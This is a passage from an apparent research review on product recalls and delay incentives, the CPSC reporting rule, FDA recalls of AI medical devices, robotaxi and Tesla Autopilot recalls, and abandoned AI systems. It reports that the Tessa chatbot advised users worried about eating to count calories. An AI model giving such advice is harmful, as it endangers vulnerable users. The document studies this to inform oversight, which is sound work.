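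Firms have a financial reason to follow another firm's recall rather than go first. The share price penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67 per cent larger than for the recalls that followed. If a follower lost US$60 million in market value, a comparable leader could lose about US$100 million. The advantage of following shrank as days passed after the first recall, and the penalty for leading grew with the time since the last cluster. A faulty part from a shared supplier could also cause some of the clustering, but it would not so easily explain why the leader's share price falls more.

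Customers also buy less from firms that were not at fault. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied 2007, when American regulators issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the toy recalls involved lead, and almost all of those toys came from China. Christmas sales fell about 30 per cent in the product categories where a manufacturer had a recall. Manufacturers of infant and preschool toys with no recalls sold about 25 per cent less than in 2005. A firm that has stayed quiet about a defect may therefore lose sales because of a rival's recall anyway, leaving it fewer sales to protect by waiting.

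### A model of delay

In *Before It's Too Late*, Wenzheng Mao, Zhanyu Dong and Hsiao-Hui Lee model when a profit-seeking firm would delay a recall it knows it must make.

1. The firm notices a possible defect and decides how much to spend on investigating it. More effort brings an answer sooner.
2. If the defect turns out to be serious, the firm chooses a recall date.
3. Waiting brings in more sales, because a recall and the publicity around it depress demand. The model assumes that sales of a new product climb as buyers influence one another, peak, and then tail off.
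4. Waiting also costs money. Every extra unit sold is another to repair and another that may injure someone, and the government's penalty grows with the time between identifying the defect and recalling the product.
5. The firm waits for as long as another week of sales brings in more than it adds in costs.

A firm is most tempted to delay a recall when it notices the defect early in the product's life, when publicity would badly hurt sales, and when the profit per unit is high compared with the cost of recalling it. A firm that expects to delay also investigates less, because the penalty for delay is counted from the end of the investigation, and it investigates even less if the defect is likely to be serious. *Before It's Too Late* finds that, for the same reason, noticing a defect earlier does not always lead to an earlier recall.

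A simplified example with invented figures shows how the chance of being caught matters. A toy maker has found a defect, and a recall would end sales. If it says nothing, it will sell 20,000 more units next month, then 16,000, 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 in the following months. Each sale earns US$40, but the maker will eventually spend US$15 recalling that unit, so it gains US$25. These sales are therefore worth US$500,000 in the first month, then US$400,000, US$300,000, US$200,000 and US$100,000. Each month of waiting adds US$50,000 in expected compensation for injuries, and if the regulator finds out first, the maker pays a fine of US$5 million.

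| Chance of being caught each month | Expected fine per month | Total cost of waiting a month | When the maker recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US$100,000 | US$150,000 | After four months |
| 6% | US$300,000 | US$350,000 | After two months |
| 10% | US$500,000 | US$550,000 | At once |

At a 2 per cent chance, the maker keeps selling through the fourth month, which is worth US$200,000, and recalls the toy before the fifth, which would cost more than it is worth. By then it has sold 56,000 more defective toys. At a 6 per cent chance, it recalls the toy after selling 36,000 more. Tripling the fine while leaving the chance at 2 per cent would have the same effect if the maker cares only about the average outcome. Injuries affect the recall date only through the compensation the maker expects to pay, so harm that victims never trace to the toy does not hasten the recall.

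The test on car sales supports one of the model's assumptions better than its conclusion. In an earlier version, *Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle*, Dong, Lee and Mao (2018) found that only recalls early in a car model's life significantly affected its later sales. They compared changes in each recalled car model's sales with changes in other models' sales over the same months. The data covered 529 car models from 27 manufacturers between January 2012 and August 2015, according to Lin (2023) in *A Summary to the Paper "Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle"*. The result does establish a motive for delay, since a firm with a young product has more to lose from a prompt recall, but it is harder to show that firms act on it. The closest evidence comes from Xie (2021), whose *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* links delays in car recalls to company debts falling due. Xie found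 that the regulator did not time its investigations around those debts, and that the firms' own chronologies were consistent with strategic timing.

### The chance of being caught

In 2010 the NHTSA office that looks for defects had 57 employees to handle about 35,000 complaints a year, more than 600 each. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) cites these figures alongside the case of General Motors, which knew by 2004 of an ignition switch that could shut off the engine while the car was moving. NHTSA considered a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. General Motors recalled 2.6 million vehicles in 2014. By August 2015 the defect had been linked to 124 deaths, and the company agreed to pay US$900 million to settle a criminal charge.

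Regulators can also discourage carmakers from disclosing defects by announcing investigations too early. NHTSA announces every investigation it opens, while its British counterpart waits until it has confirmed a defect. In a model by Cho and colleagues, both policies tempt a carmaker to hide a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Only the American policy also tempts it to hide a possible defect that could do great harm, because the announcement would scare off buyers even if there were no defect. This result is theoretical, though the researchers checked it with figures based on Toyota's recalls for unintended acceleration. They suggest keeping an investigation confidential only when the potential harm is large. That would leave drivers uninformed about the most dangerous suspected defects, and would be hard to defend after a fatal crash.

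Carmakers may start recalls to avoid consumer complaints rather than to pre-empt government orders, according to work by Colak and Bray that Cho and colleagues cite.

### The duty to report within 24 hours

For toys and most other household goods, American law tries to shorten the wait by making it an offence not to report a dangerous defect. Companies must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees these products, within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably points to a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. CPSC (1974) set the deadline in regulations that took effect on 21 March that year. The duty applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers, even if nobody has been hurt.

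A firm that is truly unsure whether it has something to report may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, CPSC presumes the firm knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. The presumption addresses a weakness that Mao, Dong and Lee identify in penalties for delay: a firm can prolong its investigation to postpone the date when it officially "knows". CPSC generally keeps reports confidential, and many lead to no corrective action, so reporting costs a firm less than a recall.

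On 4 August 2026 the treadmill company Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay US$16.875 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule. According to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026), between March 2018 and October 2022 the company received at least 874 reports of treadmills speeding up, slowing down or stopping on their own. At least 71 of the reports mentioned injuries. The company changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard, but it did not immediately tell the commission, and the treadmills were not recalled until October 2022.

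The penalty was close to the legal maximum, which the legal publisher Mondaq gives as US$17.15 million for a related series of violations. Even that may be too little to prevent delay when a product is profitable. In the toy example, a 2 per cent chance each month of being caught and fined the maximum would cost the maker an average of US$343,000 a month, and it would still wait two months. The real rule is tougher than the example in that a firm can be fined for reporting late even after it has recalled the product. But Johnson's penalty came almost four years after its recall, and managers give less weight to a distant fine than to next month's sales.

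### What the recall data leave out

All of these recall records, like the drug withdrawal lists, omit defects that companies successfully hide. If one type of firm recalls its easy cases promptly and hides the difficult ones, a regression on recall times will make it look quick because the hidden cases aren't in the data. Many cases could be missing. In *Do multinationals discriminate?*, Geng and Shi (2024) used text analysis to argue that carmakers recall too few vehicles in China, the world's largest car market.

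The toy study by Hora and colleagues measures time to recall from first sale. Like counting from a drug's launch, this does not separate slow discovery from slow response, so the 150-day and 130-day gaps do not show whether better monitoring is needed to speed up discovery or stronger penalties to speed up response. Ni and Huang (2018), in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, avoid this problem by counting from the first report of a suspected defect. Their method depends on an accurate date for that report, and a firm with something to hide has reason to obscure it.

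Makers' motives may also vary more than the models assume. Freedman and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the toys recalled in 2007 were no longer actively on sale. The makers of those toys had no sales of them left to protect, though they might still have worried about their other toys, their share prices or the cost of refunds.

The evidence on what recalls cost companies is unsettled. *Product Recall*, by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, reviewed the marketing research on recalls and found that it came entirely from the United States and dealt mostly with cars, food and consumer goods. Studies that found a drop in share prices after a recall reported falls of 0.24 to 17.36 per cent, and one study found a rise. Nobody had combined the results in a meta-analysis, and the review lists as an open question whether there is a best time to recall.

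### Which findings apply to AI companies

The trade-off between further sales and the risk of being caught can arise with any product, manufactured or not, if it earns money, its harm has consequences for the maker, and an authority may not find out. Many AI products are also new and have growing sales, the conditions under which Mao, Dong and Lee expect delayed recalls.

The cost of a fix complicates the prediction, because a provider can repair a hosted model on its own computers without collecting anything from customers. Rupp and Taylor found that makers usually start cheap recalls themselves, which suggests that AI companies will often correct faults without an order. Yet in the model of delay, a low recall cost makes waiting more attractive, because each extra sale adds little to the eventual cost of the recall. The two results are compatible, because a company might willingly correct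 a chatbot but do it late and without telling anyone, much as the treadmill maker changed its production line. If the correction also makes the product less appealing, it is no longer cheap, and the company has a reason not to act at all.

The toy results on design defects apply less clearly to AI. Every user of a given model version gets the same model, so an AI fault is rarely a bad batch, and a developer has no overseas factory to blame. If toy makers are slow to recall products with design defects because they dislike blaming themselves, AI developers should be slow too. If they are slow because design flaws are hard to trace, the comparison depends on how easily engineers can find the cause of a model's behaviour, and evidence from lead paint doesn't help to judge that. A business that builds an app on someone else's model, however, can blame its supplier and, like a toy retailer, may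 hear from customers first.

Other findings depend more on physical goods or the stock market. Chatbots have no close equivalent to tracing a contaminated batch through a supply chain. The clustering of recalls depends partly on a share price that reacts within days. A privately held AI company doesn't have one, although it might still prefer to announce bad news just after a competitor does. Automated vehicles are the obvious place to test the car findings, because their makers file recalls with the same regulator.

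AI companies may differ most from toy makers in their chance of being caught. A regulator can buy a toy and test its paint for lead, but the evidence of a chatbot's fault may be mainly in company logs that outsiders rarely see. Unless users complain or an employee speaks out, the company is in the same position as the toy maker with a 2 per cent chance of being caught.

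## AI products with official recall records

In the United States, the FDA oversees recalls of medical devices, including AI software that searches scans for signs of disease, and NHTSA oversees recalls of vehicles, including self-driving ones. Their recall records list dates, the number of units and usually a cause, so researchers can study these recalls without relying on press coverage.

The FDA also publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices, which gives a count of released products that isn't available for other kinds of AI. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers all 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024. Of the 903, 692 were for radiology and 664 were software with no hardware of their own. All but 26 reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a maker shows that its device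 is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a trial on patients, so most of these devices went through a much lighter review than a new drug does.

### What the FDA counts as a recall

In an FDA recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks FDA-enforced laws seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) quote this definition in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* and note that companies start almost all recalls themselves. The definition excludes market withdrawals, in which a company takes back a product over a minor violation or none. A maker that quietly stops selling a disappointing device may therefore never appear in the recall record.

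Recall records also include both devices that were removed from hospitals and devices that stayed there after a correction, and researchers sometimes overlook the difference. Windecker and colleagues list 43 recalled devices separately from 860 that were "available for clinical use", implying that the 43 were not. A later study of the same devices describes them as "formally withdrawn from the market". Neither paper separates removals from corrections, so the number of AI devices that recalls took out of use is unknown.

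### Survival analysis

A device that the FDA cleared last month has had almost no time for problems to appear. Lasser and colleagues faced the same difficulty with recently approved drugs and used the Kaplan–Meier method, a form of survival analysis. Researchers follow each device from clearance until its recall or the end of the study. If the study ends first, they call the device "censored" and count it only for the time they observed it.

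The result is a survival curve, which shows the share of devices not yet recalled at each age. The hazard is the rate at which makers recall the remaining devices at a given age. A hazard ratio compares this rate in two groups. A ratio of 2 means that, at any age, makers recall the remaining devices in one group at twice the rate of those in the other.

A hazard ratio can be converted into percentages. If a share S of one group gets through a period without a recall, and the other group's hazard is r times as high throughout, the other group's share is S raised to the power r. For example, if 96 per cent of one group gets through the first year and the hazard ratio is 2, the other group's share is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent. The risk of recall in that year is therefore 4 per cent in the first group and nearly 8 per cent in the second.

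### How many AI devices makers recalled, and how soon

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3 per cent). After allowing for devices with short histories, they estimated that 96.6 per cent were free of recalls after one year, 93.5 per cent after three and 91.8 per cent after five. This implies a recall risk of 3.4 per cent in the first year, about 1.6 per cent a year for the next two, and about 0.9 per cent a year after that.

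The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so the 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events. A notice covering five devices counted as five events, as did five notices about one device. Of the 182 events, 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices are still new, so some of that gap probably comes from right truncation, the effect that makes recent drug withdrawals look faster. The survival curve avoids this distortion and also shows the risk concentrated in the first year, but the paper gives no matching curve for devices without AI.

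The FDA had not closed 108 of the events (59 per cent) when the study ended, and 20 had been open for more than three years. An open file may mean that some hospitals still have the faulty version, or only that paperwork is outstanding.

Windecker and colleagues counted devices instead of events. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8 per cent), a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reused this dataset in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and gave the median more exactly as 458 days, with an interquartile range of 263 to 1,092. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence about how often recalls happen and how soon after authorisation.

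The median of 15 months is compatible with the finding that 43 per cent of recalls came in the first year because the two figures measure different things. Suppose makers recall device A at 6 months, device B at 20 months, and device C at 10, 14, 30 and 40 months. Counted by event, two of the six recalls (33 per cent) came in the first year. Counted by device, two of the three had a recall in the first year, and the median time to the first recall was 10 months. Repeat recalls always come after a device's first recall, so including them can make recalls appear to happen later.

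The same thing appears to have happened in the study by Lee and colleagues. Their survival curve implies that about half of the 60 devices had a first recall within a year, while 43 per cent of recall events occurred in that time. By the first measure, their devices were recalled slightly sooner than the 43 in the other dataset. The rest of the difference probably comes from how each team matched devices to recalls, since the 903-device list was less than three months older yet yielded 17 fewer recalled devices.

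### Whether untested devices face more recalls

In a study of 903 devices, Lee and colleagues found that those whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation were more likely to have a recall, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds of a recall are the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without, and the odds ratio compares these odds between the two groups.

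| Clinical performance study in the FDA summary | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The odds of recall were 17 to 201 for devices with no study and 13 to 492 for devices with a study, an odds ratio of about 3.2. Lee and colleagues obtained a similar figure after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

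Ren and colleagues tested the same idea with a survival model that accounted for more than 30 characteristics, and the link became much weaker. Devices whose summaries did not mention a study had a hazard ratio of 1.39. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.84 to 3.52. In the model, a typical scanner-type device with a clinical study had a 3.7 per cent chance of recall in its first year. By the formula above, a hazard ratio of 1.39 raises that to about 5 per cent, and the two ends of the interval give 3 and 12 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with a slightly lower risk when study information is missing, no difference, or triple the risk.

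The paper nevertheless lists missing information among the most significant factors, because its standard of evidence is lenient. It treats a characteristic as raising the risk if the model gives at least an 80 per cent probability that the hazard ratio is above 1, which leaves up to a 20 per cent chance that the characteristic has no effect or lowers the risk. In an ordinary analysis, a characteristic with no effect would pass such a test, in one direction or the other, 40 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues' model pulls weak estimates towards no effect, which makes such false positives rarer. Still, only two of the eleven characteristics that the paper links to recall had credible intervals that excluded a hazard ratio of 1. These were being a physical device with software rather than software alone, and having a safety notice on a European regulator's website but no matching report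 in the FDA's database.

The finding is also narrower than the paper's hypothesis, because it covers only the 180 devices whose summaries didn't mention clinical studies. The paper doesn't list as higher-risk the 218 devices whose makers said they had done no clinical studies, although those devices had a slightly higher raw recall rate.

Neither estimate settles how much clinical testing matters. The odds ratio of 2.8 may be too high because Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. Makers recalled 12.1 per cent of the physical devices in the 903, against 2.1 per cent of the standalone software, so if makers of physical devices are also more likely to skip clinical studies, hardware explains part of the apparent effect of skipping them. The hazard ratio of 1.39 may be too low because Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and makers had reported after release. If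 poor testing lets through a fault that leads to reports and then to a recall, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

The most plausible reading is that missing clinical evidence modestly increases risk, which would fit what happens with other products that reach the market after little testing. But 43 or 60 recalled devices are too few to show whether the increase is a third or threefold. Windecker and colleagues also point out that some devices, such as software that only sorts a radiologist's work list, need no clinical study.

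Recall was more strongly associated with being a public company than with missing validation, with an odds ratio of 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of recall events and nearly 99 per cent of recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Other explanations are at least as likely. A large company has more customers to notice a fault and a bigger legal department to insist on reporting it. A small private company with software in only three hospitals might never hear about the same defect.

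### What goes wrong with AI devices

Ren and colleagues also collected problem reports from the FDA's database and from safety notices on the websites of 18 European regulators. The most common problem among the 43 recalled devices was usage, meaning that people had not used the device as its maker expected. It was reported for 12 of them, compared with 11 for software operation and 10 for wrong or unexpected output. The researchers recorded whether anyone had ever reported a problem with the device but did not establish that the problem caused the recall, so their data do not support the claim in the paper's summary that usage problems "most often triggered recalls".

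Companies rarely blame users when they explain AI device recalls to the FDA. Of the 162 recalls that Chen and colleagues examined, 68 (42 per cent) had software design recorded as the root cause, and only two had use error. Companies were still investigating another 37. The near absence of use error is notable because these causes come mainly from the manufacturers, which would often find it convenient to blame the user. A radiologist may misuse a program because its design invites the mistake, so a record that cites use error and one that cites software design can both be right about the same event.

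Software design accounts for only 7 per cent of recalls across all 510(k) devices, but most of those devices, such as surgical screws, contain no software, so the figure is a poor comparison for AI devices. Chen and colleagues also compared AI devices with a group of software-related devices, where the share was 32 per cent. They built that group partly by searching recall records for the word "software", so it included every recall blamed on software design. The true share for ordinary medical software could be quite different.

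Postmarket reports gave no warning about 22 of the 43 recalled devices, which Ren and colleagues found in neither the American nor the European data. Like spontaneous reports about drugs, these reports depend on someone noticing the fault, and a clinician who sees a scan marked "normal" may have no reason to doubt it. Devices with a European notice had a higher hazard of recall, but companies publish those notices to announce corrective action. A European notice and an American recall will sometimes concern the same repair, and in those cases the notice can't serve as an early warning of the recall.

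### Recalls of automated vehicles

Studies of medical devices can only count recalls, because the database contains little information about how each decision was made. Vehicle makers must give NHTSA a chronology of the events that led to a recall, so the trigger and the delay before the recall are often visible. The cases below come from robotaxi companies, whose cars have no driver, and from Tesla, whose driver-assistance system requires an attentive driver.

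On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over to the kerb with the pedestrian trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless service nationwide. On 7 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay still after such a collision. The cars were already off the road by then, and Cruise never resumed driverless service. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

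Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after a federal investigation of its Autopilot system. NHTSA had opened the investigation in August 2021, after cars using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside, the first in January 2018. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it sent the cars software that gave inattentive drivers more warnings. Autopilot stayed available throughout. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued.

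Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the longest record. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), its cars had been hitting chains and gates strung across roads since at least December 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. The company finished updating all its cars on 26 December 2024 but did not file the recall until 12 May 2025, 137 days later. Waymo wrote that its safety board chose a recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations".

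The school bus recall shows how an update can create a defect. Waymo's cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could now classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive past while the bus's lights were still flashing. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. Waymo's safety board compared the cars' behaviour with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided on a recall on 2 December. The company filed it on 10 December.

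In 2026, the incidents that triggered a recall happened on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove into a closed construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, five more on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The company restricted freeway driving and added operational safeguards after the Phoenix events. After the Bay Area events, it restricted freeway driving again, developed new software, and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

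*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, even with the new software, Waymo's cars had eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's motor vehicle department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and filed a recall on 19 November, before it had a final repair, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A second recall filed that day covered cars that failed to respond properly to police directing traffic, a fault Waymo had finished correcting on 6 November.

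| Recall | Trigger | First incident to filing | What happened to the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | One severe injury, then a state suspension | 36 days | Driverless service had already stopped, and never returned |
| Tesla Autopilot, December 2023 | Federal investigation of crashes | Almost six years | Stayed on the road; new software |
| Waymo, gates and chains, May 2025 | Federal investigation of collisions | 890 days | Stayed on the road; new software in place 137 days before filing |
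| Waymo, school buses, December 2025 | Company's own monitoring | 79 days | Stayed on the road; new software in place 23 days before filing |
| Waymo, construction zones, June 2026 | 13 entries into closed freeway areas | 62 days | Off freeways for 37 days from 19 May, then new software |
| Waymo, closed lanes, November 2026 | 11 more incidents, then a state ban | 49 days at most | Off freeways; no final repair yet |

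Both delays of more than two years ended in recalls that followed federal investigations. This doesn't show that investigations slow companies down, since regulators tend to investigate problems that companies haven't dealt with. Waymo's delays since 2025 may be shorter partly because its fleet has grown. Its recalls covered 444 cars in February 2024 and 4,488 in November 2026, and ten times as many cars will run into the same rare situation about ten times as often. Waymo may also have become quicker to file recalls after the gates and chains case.

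Whether Waymo stopped its cars seems to have depended on how easily it could keep them away from the danger. A robotaxi can avoid freeways and still carry passengers across a city, so in the freeway cases Waymo could restrict just that part of the service. Robotaxis can't avoid school buses, and Waymo left its cars running during the school bus problem. Police issued 12 citations for it between 25 September and 14 November, the last while the update was still going out. A chatbot provider could restrict part of its service in a similar way by switching off a single function.

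The severity of harm is a poor predictor of recalls. Waymo's gate, school bus and freeway incidents led to recalls, though none of them injured anyone. When a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, two federal agencies opened investigations, but none of Waymo's later recalls concerns that collision. Recalls address defects that can recur, and a single serious crash may not reveal one.

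### Dates in the filings

As with troglitazone, the length of the delay depends on which dates a researcher uses. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the construction zone recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), gives 12 June as the date of Waymo's report. The copies of the report on NHTSA's website are dated 17 June and 2 July because Waymo amended it. Using the latest copy would add 20 days to the delay.

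The start date is harder to check because companies write their own chronologies. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) traces a recall over flooded roads to a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car drove into deep water. Waymo restricted its cars the same day. Traffic Technology Today dates the filing to 30 April, but also reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April. The delay before filing was 10 days counting from the 20 April event, or 26 counting from the earlier one. The filing does not mention the 4 April event, which may not have counted because the recall concerns only higher-speed roads.

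### Repairs that never enter the record

The largest gap in both sets of records is that they omit software updates that companies don't call recalls. Lee and colleagues name this as a limitation of their study, and it may distort comparisons as well as totals. The maker of a faulty scanner may have to send an engineer to every hospital, which is hard to do without an official notice, whereas a maker of standalone software can correct a fault in the next release. Labelling may therefore explain part of the difference between the recall rates of 2.1 per cent for standalone programs and 12.1 per cent for physical devices. If about 67 of the 650 standalone programs with no recall, or one in ten, had received unlabelled safety repairs, counting them would make the two rates equal.

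The Waymo filings show how such repairs could go unrecorded. Waymo says it had already marked collisions with gates and chains as an area for improvement, and was working on updates, when NHTSA began its investigation. Without the investigation, those updates might have gone out as ordinary releases. The school bus repair also included other changes to how cars behave around buses, but the filing contains no details about them.

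A recall filed after the repair still makes the defect public and gives the regulator an official remedy to check. NHTSA did this after Waymo's school bus recall. On 9 November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the company said that every car had the new software, as Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports.

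Of the filings in the two regulators' records, Waymo's come closest to what a record of chatbot corrections would need. Waymo owns every affected car and updates them all itself, much as a provider controls a hosted model, so it has no other owners to notify and no unrepaired cars to track down. Its filings also identify the defective product by software release, for example every release from that of 20 August 2025 up to that of 5 November. Chatbot providers have no duty to publish anything similar.

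## Collections of abandoned AI systems

Researchers have used news reports, court papers and public records requests to build their own collections of AI products that no official recall record covers. They classify each case by details such as who objected, what harm they alleged and how the owner responded.

Most of these collections count "abandonment", a wider term than withdrawal. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or possible harms. The definition covers tools that an organisation planned but never deployed.

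The researchers read every incident posted in three databases of AI harm by the end of 2023, searched the web, and asked campaigners and other researchers for cases. They then chose 40 systems with enough public documentation to build a dated timeline, including chatbots, welfare formulas and police facial recognition. Owners or authorities had abandoned 24, and the other 16 were still in use.

The researchers picked cases for variety and good documentation, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't measure how often campaigns succeed. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, counts as abandoned even though its maker changed its name and kept selling to other police forces.

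### Six phases and the Tessa chatbot

Johnson and colleagues found that campaigns against an algorithm tend to pass through six phases. One of their examples is Tessa, a free chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association launched in February 2022 for people worried about eating and body image.

| Phase | What happens | Tessa, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Outsiders learn that a system exists or may do harm | The broadcaster NPR reports that the association has fired its helpline staff, who had decided to unionise, and means to send people to Tessa instead |
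| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence about the system | Not a separate step in the published timeline |
| Dissemination | Critics spread the evidence | Five days later, an activist posts screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as to count calories, and the post goes viral |
| Dialogue | The owner answers its critics, or refuses to | A vice-president of the association accuses the activist of lying, then deletes the comment and retracts it |
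| Decision | The owner or an authority repairs, keeps or abandons the system | Two days after the post, the association announces that it will shut Tessa down |
| Death | The system ends, and people deal with its after-effects | Tessa goes offline |

Tessa had been available for 15 months when the screenshots appeared, and the association acted two days later. Noticing the problem therefore took almost all of the time to withdrawal. The timeline does not show when Tessa began giving such advice, so the danger may have gone unnoticed for less than 15 months. The bot attracted close attention only after a news story about a labour dispute, and without that story the advice might have gone unreported for longer.

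The phases that Johnson and colleagues describe fit failed campaigns against AI systems as well as successful ones, so they can't predict which will succeed. Jordan launched Takaful, a programme that uses an algorithm to allocate cash to poor families, in May 2019. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents about it in October 2021. A year later, the agency in charge told the group that, after complaints, it had stopped using the algorithm to set payment amounts and now used it to decide who was eligible. Human Rights Watch published its findings in June 2023 and large news outlets covered them, but Jordan kept the system. Johnson and colleagues say they did not intend the phases as steps for campaigners to follow.

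### Why some systems fell faster

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who did not know about them. Pittsburgh began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, when the researchers involved published a paper. Critics did not get confirmation that the pilot had ended until June 2020, when the city said so. Tessa's users, by contrast, knew they were talking to a chatbot and could take a screenshot of anything alarming.

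Access also matters when critics want to test a system. Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot, but outsiders can't run families through a child-welfare scoring tool. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers were able to test a formula for allocating home care because the state published it before using it. They had home-care nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, and outside researchers concluded that the formula would severely cut care for a large group of people.

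Consumer products may also have been withdrawn quickly for a simpler reason. Chatbots often stand alone, so the owner can switch one off without rebuilding anything else. By contrast, when courts struck down algorithms that decided who qualified for care, officials had to train people to do the assessments. Many of the consumer products in the collection were also standalone, and 40 cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Johnson and colleagues compared timelines case by case, without a statistical test, so the difference in speed is a pattern they noticed rather than one they measured.

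Owners themselves chose to drop most of the abandoned systems. Few publicly explained why, and those who did usually mentioned harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure or financial forecasts also influenced some decisions, but this rarely appears in public documents.

Cases that ended through courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent about 2,000 hours and more than US$40,000 on expert advice before they reached a settlement. This doesn't prove that going to court slows a withdrawal, because, as with federal investigations of carmakers, people tend to sue over systems that owners have refused to withdraw.

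The two routes can also overlap. Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used facial recognition to watch shoppers in more than 200 stores and stopped after a Reuters investigation in 2020. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned the chain from using the technology for five years. Johnson and colleagues cite the case as an example of abandonment through a regulator, although the company had already stopped.

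### Press coverage before the decision

News coverage often came shortly before a decision to abandon a system. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool that scored calls about possible child abuse. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported concerns that such tools could worsen racial disparities in child welfare. US Senator Ron Wyden immediately contacted the department with questions about racial bias, and two weeks after the story the department decided to stop using its tool.

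Given the timing, the story probably prompted the decision, directly or through the senator. But Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, whose tool Oregon had used as a model, kept its own version despite criticism from journalists and researchers. Press coverage can therefore hasten a withdrawal, but it does not always lead to one.

The wider pattern is weaker evidence than the Oregon case because Johnson and colleagues found many of their cases in databases compiled from news reports and needed public documents to build each timeline. A company that quietly dropped a harmful system before any journalist noticed would be unlikely to appear in the collection. Press coverage would therefore seem to precede most withdrawals even if it caused few of them.

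Johnson and colleagues also found that complaints settled in private were less likely to lead to a fix or a withdrawal. When users complained that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, the company replied only after one complaint went viral, and then invited the person who had made it to a private call. That person believed afterwards that Zoom was serious about fixing the fault, but the public did not learn what the company had promised.

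### Reasons in public records and in developers' accounts

Organisations also drop AI systems because they cost too much or don't work. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) counts all kinds of reasons for abandoning systems, using two sources.

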